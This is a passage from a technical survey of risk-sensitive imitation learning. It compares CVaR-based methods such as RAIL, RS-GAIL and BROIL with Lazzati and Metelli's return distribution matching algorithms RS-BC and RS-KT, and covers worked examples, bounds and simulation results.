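3. Lower $U$ at returns that the computed policy gets more often than the demonstrator does, and raise it at returns that the demonstrator gets more often.
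4. Adjust the result so that $U$ never decreases and isn't too steep.

Under the true utility function $U$, no policy has a higher expected utility than the demonstrator's. The algorithm averages its guesses of $U$, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that with enough data and iterations, the demonstrator's policy is close to optimal under this average. With a single environment, many utility functions can fit the data well, so the average may still differ from $U$. When they ran the algorithm on their lab members' answers, very large step sizes worked best, which they attribute to the large number of utility functions that fit.

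The assumption that the demonstrator maximises expected utility doesn't fit the drivers who minimise CVaR. In any one environment, such a driver behaves like someone whose utility is flat for costs below VaR and falls steadily above it. But VaR differs between environments, so the point where utility starts to fall also changes, and in general no single $U$ fits every environment. Lazzati and Metelli point to work by Cheng and colleagues, who instead infer a CVaR-based attitude and design new environments to reduce the ambiguity, but assume a memoryless demonstrator.

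Learning the reward and the utility function together remains an open problem in Lazzati and Metelli's setting. An adversarial imitator would face this problem because it starts without a reward. Earlier methods inferred both, but they relied on memoryless demonstrators or on a simpler model of the environment, in which the same random event affects every action at a given stage.

### Caution that the designer sets

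A designer who wants to improve on the demonstrator doesn't need to know the demonstrator's attitude. Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, and the one that Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) propose in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* both let the designer choose how cautious to be. They also use CVaR, but of quantities quite different from the trajectory cost in RAIL and RS-GAIL:

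| Method | Quantity whose tail CVaR averages | Source of the randomness |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL | Learned cost of the learner's episode | The policy and the environment |
| RS-GAIL | Learned cost of an episode, for learner and demonstrator | The policy and the environment |
| BROIL | Expected return of a policy | Uncertainty about the reward function |
| Aboudonia and Hovakimyan | How far the next state crosses a safety limit | Disturbances to the system |

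BROIL, which PG-BROIL later extended to continuous control, works with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. If $R$ is a reward function drawn from this distribution and $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the policy's expected return under it, BROIL solves

$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,E[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[\psi(\pi,R)].$$

Here $\lambda=1$ is the risk-neutral end, the opposite of its role in RS-GAIL, and CVaR averages the lowest returns.

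In the commuting example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a 90-minute trip matters as much as 300 minutes would, perhaps because the passenger could miss a flight. The short cut's expected cost is 48 in that case and 27 otherwise, which averages 29.1. This is below the main road's 30, so a risk-neutral learner still takes the short cut. With a tail fraction of 0.1, BROIL's CVaR term is 48 for the short cut and 30 for the main road, so a cautious designer's learner takes the main road.

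If it is certain that only travel time matters, however, the short cut has a known expected travel time of 27 minutes. BROIL then assigns it no risk, even though one trip in ten takes 90 minutes, because BROIL protects only against misunderstanding the demonstrator and not against chance variation in travel time.

One of Brown and colleagues' tests had no demonstrator. The task was to decide when to replace machine parts in a factory. The cost of not replacing them was uncertain and grew more extreme as the machines aged. The risk-neutral policy never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest of four age groups and sometimes in the two before it.

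With a demonstrator, BROIL can instead use the policy's return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward function. This makes departures from the demonstrations look riskier. In a grid world with one demonstration that stayed on white squares, the cautious policy based on this difference avoided the red squares, while the policy based on plain return crossed one. Like RS-GAIL, BROIL uses the demonstrator as a reference point here, but it doesn't try to match the demonstrator's tail.

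Aboudonia and Hovakimyan's method requires the designer to specify the danger as a set of linear limits on the system's state, such as the edge of a no-fly zone. At each point of a demonstration, the method predicts the next state under the learner's action. Disturbances make that state uncertain, so the method computes the CVaR of the amount by which it crosses the nearest limit. Keeping this CVaR at or below zero keeps the chance of crossing at or below the chosen tail fraction.

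The method doesn't know the distribution of the disturbances either, so it guards against every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the predicted state. The distance is a version of Wasserstein that squares how far probability moves, averages the squares and takes the root. For one limit and a tail fraction $\delta$, the worst distribution moves a fraction $\delta$ of the probability straight towards the limit. If that part moves a distance $t$, then $\delta t^2=\rho^2$, so $t=\rho/\sqrt\delta$. With $n$ limits, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan divide the tail fraction equally among them, which gives the condition

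$$c_j^\top z-d_j+\frac{\lVert c_j\rVert\,\rho}{\sqrt{\delta/n}}\le0$$

for each limit $c_j^\top x\le d_j$, where $z$ is the predicted next state. In effect, the learner has to keep a safety margin. With two limits, $\rho=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 0.06.

Training penalises the learner only where this condition fails, and elsewhere the learner imitates the demonstrator. In the test, a simulated drone learned from ten demonstrations of flying in a circle with a radius of 0.8, inside a region that ended at 0.8 in two directions, so the demonstrator touched the limits. With standard imitation, the drone crossed them, even with a controller that corrected for disturbances. With the new method, it followed the demonstrator's path along most of the circle and flew inside it near the limits.

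Aboudonia and Hovakimyan plot these flights but don't report how often each method crossed a limit. They also set $\rho$ by hand, so the guarantee holds only if the designer guessed the size of the disturbances correctly. Because the condition covers only one step ahead from states that the demonstrator visited, it doesn't limit the total cost of an episode, which RAIL and RS-GAIL are designed to limit.

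## Is it enough to match one CVaR level with a policy that has no memory?

RAIL and RS-GAIL both use a single CVaR level and train a memoryless policy. Lazzati and Metelli argue in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that one CVaR level describes only a small part of the return distribution, and that memoryless policies can't express many risk-sensitive behaviours. They propose matching the whole return distribution with a policy that keeps track of the reward it has collected.

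The first objection matters most when the learner has memory. If the learner and demonstrator are both memoryless, matching their occupancy measures exactly also matches their return distributions, so the choice of CVaR level makes no difference. A learner with memory can match the demonstrator's mean and one CVaR level but still differ elsewhere in the return distribution.

### What one CVaR level leaves open

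Take a ten-step task with one state and two actions, where one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The demonstrator takes the rewarded action four times in half of all episodes and six times in the other half. The learner takes it twice in a quarter of episodes and six times in the rest. (CVaR here averages the lowest returns, so higher is better.)

| | Demonstrator | Learner |
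|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR at 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Variance | 1 | 3 |

RS-GAIL with a tail fraction of 0.5 can't distinguish these policies, even though it compares them under every cost function. Without discounting, an episode's cost depends only on how often each action occurs. Under both policies, episodes in the costliest half contain the rewarded action an average of six times if that action costs more, and four times if the other action does.

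A policy chosen for one level can also do very badly at another. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, computed CVaR-optimal strategies for a gambler who starts with 5 and plays five games, with an 80 per cent chance of winning each. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean, but it ends with nothing in about two thirds of runs and with 160 in the rest. The best strategy for the worst 72 per cent of runs averages 16.7 over those runs, but the worst quarter of its runs all end with nothing. The best strategy for roughly the worst quarter of runs averages 7.4 over that quarter. For the worst 2.5 per cent of runs, the best strategy is never to bet.

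### Why the best decision depends on the cost so far

Suppose the driver from the commuting example has to cross a drawbridge before choosing a route, and on half of all days the bridge causes a delay of 40 minutes. As before, the main road takes 30 minutes, and the short cut takes 90 minutes on one trip in ten and 20 otherwise. The driver wants the lowest CVaR of total travel time at a tail fraction of 0.5:

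| Choice after the bridge | CVaR at 0.5, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Always the main road | 70 |
| Always the short cut | 70 |
| Main road if there was no delay, short cut if there was | 67 |

A day with a delay is already among the worst half, so only the average matters from then on, and the short cut has the lower average. On a day without a delay, the main road keeps the trip out of the tail, while the short cut might put it there. A memoryless driver can't choose a route based on whether there was a delay. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the CVaR is 70 whatever the probability of taking the short cut.

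Bäuerle and Ott showed that this dependence has a simple form. They start from the minimisation formula for CVaR and hold $\nu$ fixed, so the task is to minimise the expected excess of total cost over $\nu$. Each cost the agent pays uses up part of this allowance. After a cost of $c_t$, the remaining allowance is

$$\nu_{t+1}=\frac{\nu_t-c_t}{\gamma},$$

where dividing by the discount factor restates the allowance in terms of the next step's costs. In the driving example, $\nu$ is 30, so the driver reaches the junction with an allowance of 30 on a good day and −10 after a delay.

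They proved that an optimal policy needs only the current state, the remaining allowance and, in a task of fixed length, the number of steps left. The proof assumes bounded costs and some technical conditions that guarantee an optimum exists. Finding the right $\nu$ still requires a search, which can be slow because each trial value requires solving a full decision problem and the resulting curve isn't generally convex.

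Whether a policy needs memory also depends on what the state contains. In the betting game, the state is the gambler's capital, which reflects everything won or lost so far, so a policy that sees the capital and the game number needs no memory. A robot's camera image usually doesn't show the rewards or costs accumulated so far.

### A task that no memoryless policy can copy

Lazzati and Metelli prove the second objection with a three-step task:

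1. In the first step, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability.
2. In the second step, the agent earns 1 in the first of these states and 0 in the other, whatever it does.
3. In the third step, both paths lead to the same final state, where one action earns 0 and the other earns 1.

The demonstrator picks the action that earns 0 after the lucky path and the action that earns 1 after the unlucky one, so the return is always 1.

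A memoryless learner doesn't know which path it took. Knowing the step number, which Lazzati and Metelli allow, doesn't help. Suppose it picks the action that earns 0 with probability $q$. Its return is then 0 with probability $q/2$, 1 with probability $1/2$, and 2 with probability $(1-q)/2$. Turning this distribution into the demonstrator's means moving half of the probability by one unit, so the Wasserstein distance is

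$$\frac q2\times1+\frac{1-q}2\times1=\frac12$$

for every $q$. No amount of data or training can bring a memoryless learner closer.

Despite this distance, the learner with $q=0$ earns 1 or 2, so it never earns less than the demonstrator and earns more half of the time. Someone who always prefers more reward wouldn't behave like this demonstrator, because always choosing the rewarded action is at least as good on both paths. The example therefore proves that memoryless policies are limited, but doesn't show that the limit would arise with a sensible demonstrator.

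The driver in the drawbridge example has a reason to use memory. Lazzati and Metelli's paper on learning utilities also describes a task in which a demonstrator who maximises expected utility outperforms the best memoryless policy by 0.5. Most of their lab members also based their choices on how much they had already earned, as the previous section described.

### Matching the whole return distribution

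If $\eta^\pi$ is the return distribution of policy $\pi$ under the demonstrator's reward, Lazzati and Metelli want the learner to solve

$$\min_\pi W(\eta^\pi,\eta^{\pi_E}),$$

where the minimum covers all policies, including those with memory. They call this return distribution matching.

If we run each policy for the same large number of episodes, sort each set of returns from lowest to highest, and pair them in order, the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the returns is the average gap within the pairs. In the ten-step example, the returns are equal in half of the pairs and differ by 2 in the other half, so the distance is 1.

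A small distance limits several other differences at once. For a task with $T$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1:

- The means differ by at most $W$, because the difference in means is the average gap with its sign.
- The CVaRs at tail fraction $\alpha$ differ by at most $W/\alpha$, the bound derived earlier.
- The variances differ by at most $4T\,W$, because squaring a return between 0 and $T$ magnifies a small change by at most $2T$, and the variance contains two squared terms.

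The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a tail fraction before training, although the CVaR bound is weak for small tails.

Matching the return distribution in total variation, a stricter measure, would take far more data. Total variation compares the probability of each exact return, so it treats returns of 1 and 1.001 as completely different. Lazzati and Metelli construct a task whose rewards are different powers of ten, which gives every trajectory its own return. An algorithm then has to match the probability of each trajectory. They prove that with $S$ states and $T$ steps, for any algorithm there is a demonstrator for which the expected error is still at least 0.18 after $(S-1)^{T-1}-1$ demonstrations, even if the algorithm is given the complete task. With 11 states and six steps, that is 99,999 demonstrations.

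### Adding the reward so far to the state

A policy that depends on the entire history would be impractical to store or learn, so Lazzati and Metelli use policies that depend on the step number, the current state and the reward collected so far. The idea comes from risk-sensitive planning. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) added a rounded running cost and a step counter to the state, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still tracks accumulated cost as an extra state variable.

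Let $G_t$ be the reward collected before step $t$. The policy that Lazzati and Metelli aim for is

$$\pi_t(a\mid s,g)=\frac{P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a,\;G_t=g\mid\pi_E)}{P(s_t=s,\;G_t=g\mid\pi_E)}.$$

Suppose a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, after collecting a reward of $g$, as often as the demonstrator does on average over all the histories that lead to that state and reward. This policy provably has exactly the demonstrator's return distribution, whatever else the demonstrator remembers.

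The proof is by induction over the steps. At the first step, learner and demonstrator are in the same state with no reward. If each combination of state and reward so far is equally likely for both at some step, the formula makes them match on the next action too. The environment then moves both in the same way, so they match at the next step. After the last step, the reward so far is the return, so both have the same return distribution. In the three-step task, the learner reaches the final state with a reward of 0 or 1, which shows which path it took.

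The same argument shows that the policy has the demonstrator's occupancy measure, since summing the matching probabilities over all values of $g$ removes the reward from them. The policy therefore keeps GAIL's main advantage, matching the demonstrator's mean under every cost function, and also matches the whole distribution for the known reward.

The running total $g$ can still take too many values. In the task built from powers of ten, every history has a different total, so tracking the total is the same as remembering the whole history. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a multiple of a small number $\theta$, which leaves at most about $T/\theta$ totals and changes a return by at most $T\theta/2$. The policy matches the demonstrator's distribution of rounded returns exactly. Converting each distribution back to true returns adds at most $T\theta/2$, so the distance between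 them is at most $T\theta$. With five steps and $\theta=0.05$, there are 101 possible totals and the bound is 0.25.

### Two algorithms

RS-BC (risk-sensitive behaviour cloning) estimates this policy directly from the demonstrations:

1. Round the rewards and compute the running total at every step of every demonstration.
2. For each combination of step, state and running total, count how often the demonstrator took each action.
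3. Choose actions with the observed frequencies, or uniformly at random if the combination never occurred.

The algorithm never interacts with the environment. It doesn't need the reward function either, if the demonstrations include the reward received at each step.

RS-KT (risk-sensitive imitation with known transitions) also requires the environment's transition probabilities and the reward for every state-action pair:

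1. Round the rewards and make a histogram of the demonstrations' total returns.
2. Build a larger task in which the state also contains the running total.
3. Find an occupancy measure of this larger task whose return distribution is as close as possible to the histogram.
4. Divide the occupancy measure by its state totals to get a policy, as for GAIL.

The third step is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The return distribution and the constraints on valid occupancy measures are linear, and the Wasserstein distance becomes linear with a few extra variables. Memoryless policies in the larger task correspond to the policies Lazzati and Metelli want in the original one.

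Lazzati and Metelli prove that each algorithm gets within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the following numbers of demonstrations are enough, up to constants and, for RS-BC, logarithmic factors:

$$\text{RS-BC: }\;\frac{S\,T^6}{\varepsilon^3}\ln\frac1\delta\Big(A+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)\qquad\qquad\text{RS-KT: }\;\frac{T^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

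The bound for RS-KT doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, because it uses the demonstrations only to estimate the distribution of a single number, the return, and computes everything else from its model of the environment. RS-BC has to learn what to do in each combination of state and running total. Its bound is also worse than the best one for ordinary imitation, which grows with $T^3/\varepsilon^2$.

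These are worst-case guarantees, and the one for RS-BC is extremely loose. For two states, two actions and five steps, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $\delta=0.05$, the constants in the proofs give about 2,950 demonstrations for RS-KT and nearly three trillion for RS-BC. In simulations of tasks this size, both had an average error below 0.1 after 20 demonstrations.

Guarantees are even harder to obtain for small tails. Keeping the CVaR at level 0.05 within a given margin requires a distance 20 times smaller than keeping the mean within the same margin. This increases the bound by a factor of 400 for RS-KT and about 8,000 for RS-BC.

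Another drawback of RS-KT's efficient approach is that its objective contains only the distribution of returns, so any behaviour that produces the right distribution satisfies it. If the reward counts only delivered parcels, a delivery robot could match the demonstrator's distribution of deliveries while driving on the pavement. RS-BC avoids this problem to the extent that its estimates are accurate, because its target policy has the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Lazzati and Metelli report only distances between return distributions, so their simulations don't show how much the behaviour of RS-KT's policies differed from the demonstrator's.

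### Simulations on random tasks

The behavioural cloning results given earlier come from a larger set of simulations by Lazzati and Metelli, with 50 random tasks per setting and three sets of demonstrations per task. They also tested RS-BC, RS-KT and MIMIC-MD, a method that knows the transition probabilities but learns a memoryless policy. These are the average Wasserstein distances from the demonstrator with 10,000 demonstrations:

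| Setting | RS-BC | RS-KT | Cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 2 actions, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Same size, coarser rounding ($\theta=0.5$) | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Same size, memoryless demonstrator | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 2 states, 2 actions, 20 steps | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| 50 states, 5 actions, 5 steps | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

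In the first setting, RS-BC's error was less than a tenth of cloning's. By the $1/\alpha$ bound, a distance of 0.005 allows a CVaR gap of at most 0.1 at a tail fraction of 0.05. RS-BC's advantage was smaller with few demonstrations. With 20, its error was 0.081, compared with 0.099 for cloning.

When the demonstrator was memoryless, plain cloning did best at every dataset size. RS-BC divides the demonstrations among many running totals, which wastes data if the demonstrator ignores the total. With 20 demonstrations, RS-BC's error was 0.102, compared with 0.085 for plain cloning. A designer who is confident that the demonstrator reacts only to the current state therefore has no reason to add the running total.

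Rounding affected RS-KT much more than RS-BC. Most of the simulations used rewards in multiples of 0.03 but rounded them to multiples of 0.05. In separate simulations of the smallest tasks without this mismatch, RS-KT's error fell to 0.004, the same as RS-BC's. With coarse rounding, RS-KT did worse than cloning because it was matching an inaccurate histogram. RS-BC still copies the demonstrator's actions, so a coarse running total only gives it less information about when to take them.

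The largest test had 300 states, five actions and five steps. Even with 10,000 demonstrations, RS-BC had an error of 0.166, about the same as with 20, and cloning did no better. The histogram that RS-KT uses was within 0.043 of the demonstrator's return distribution after 300 demonstrations and within 0.008 after 10,000. To save computing time, Lazzati and Metelli didn't run RS-KT itself in this test and relied on a proof that its error is at most about twice the histogram's. The histogram results and the proof support their claim about how much data RS-KT needs, but its linear program would have had about 750,000 variables, so computation may be the main obstacle in larger tasks.

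The demonstrators in these simulations used random matrices to turn each history of states and actions into action probabilities, so they weren't trying to avoid bad outcomes or pursue any other goal. The results therefore show how much return error comes from ignoring an arbitrary use of memory. A risk-averse person might use memory more or less than these demonstrators did, and the tasks contained none of the rare episodes with very bad outcomes that motivated RAIL.

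The comparison also doesn't show how well the best memoryless policy could do. Cloning and MIMIC-MD aim to match the demonstrator's behaviour, and another memoryless policy might have a closer return distribution. Lazzati and Metelli couldn't find that policy because the search doesn't appear to be convex. So some of cloning's 0.068 may come from its objective rather than its lack of memory.

The experiments didn't include RAIL or RS-GAIL. A comparison would have been uneven anyway, because RS-BC and RS-KT are given the reward, while the adversarial methods have to learn a cost. It is also unclear how to use RS-BC and RS-KT beyond small tasks, since both store a separate entry for every combination of step, state and running total.

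### When the reward is unknown

Without a known reward, the learner can't compute a running total. Lazzati and Metelli therefore propose a cautious version of their objective, which minimises the largest distance between the two return distributions under any reward function. They prove that about $SAT^3/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, again up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the demonstrator's return distribution under every reward at once. But turning these estimates into a policy requires solving a minimax problem over all policies with memory. Their theorem assumes access to a solver for this problem, and they have no practical algorithm for it.

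In an intermediate case, the learner has a short list of candidate rewards that includes the true one. The policy can then keep a running total for each candidate, but the number of combinations of totals grows exponentially with the number of candidates. With three candidates, five steps and $\theta=0.05$, there are about a million combinations for each state and step. Lazzati and Metelli extend the idea to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with weights that may change from step to step. The extension works if the weights stay the same throughout an episode, but if they change, the running totals of the features no longer determine the return, so matching them isn't enough.

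An adversarial learner could use the discriminator's accumulated output as its running total, but each discriminator update would change what a given total means. A recurrent network would avoid this problem because it learns what to remember. With memory, RS-GAIL's learner could copy the balanced demonstrator in the two-step task, but the first objection would then matter more. No published work appears to use either approach with RAIL or RS-GAIL.

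Return distribution matching has had little direct follow-up so far, and there appears to be no independent test of RS-BC or RS-KT. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which cites the work on return distribution matching, does not assume a known reward and instead learns a distribution over rewards. It compares return distributions using stochastic dominance, where one distribution dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold.

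*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a small imitation task that raises a different problem. The demonstration is a single run in which the agent took a risky action twice and by luck avoided a state it could never leave. The learner must either imitate the whole run and risk getting trapped, or imitate only its safer part. Matching return distributions doesn't settle this choice. If a small set of demonstrations happens to contain no accidents, RS-KT's histogram contains none either, and the algorithm aims for returns that the demonstrator achieved partly by luck.
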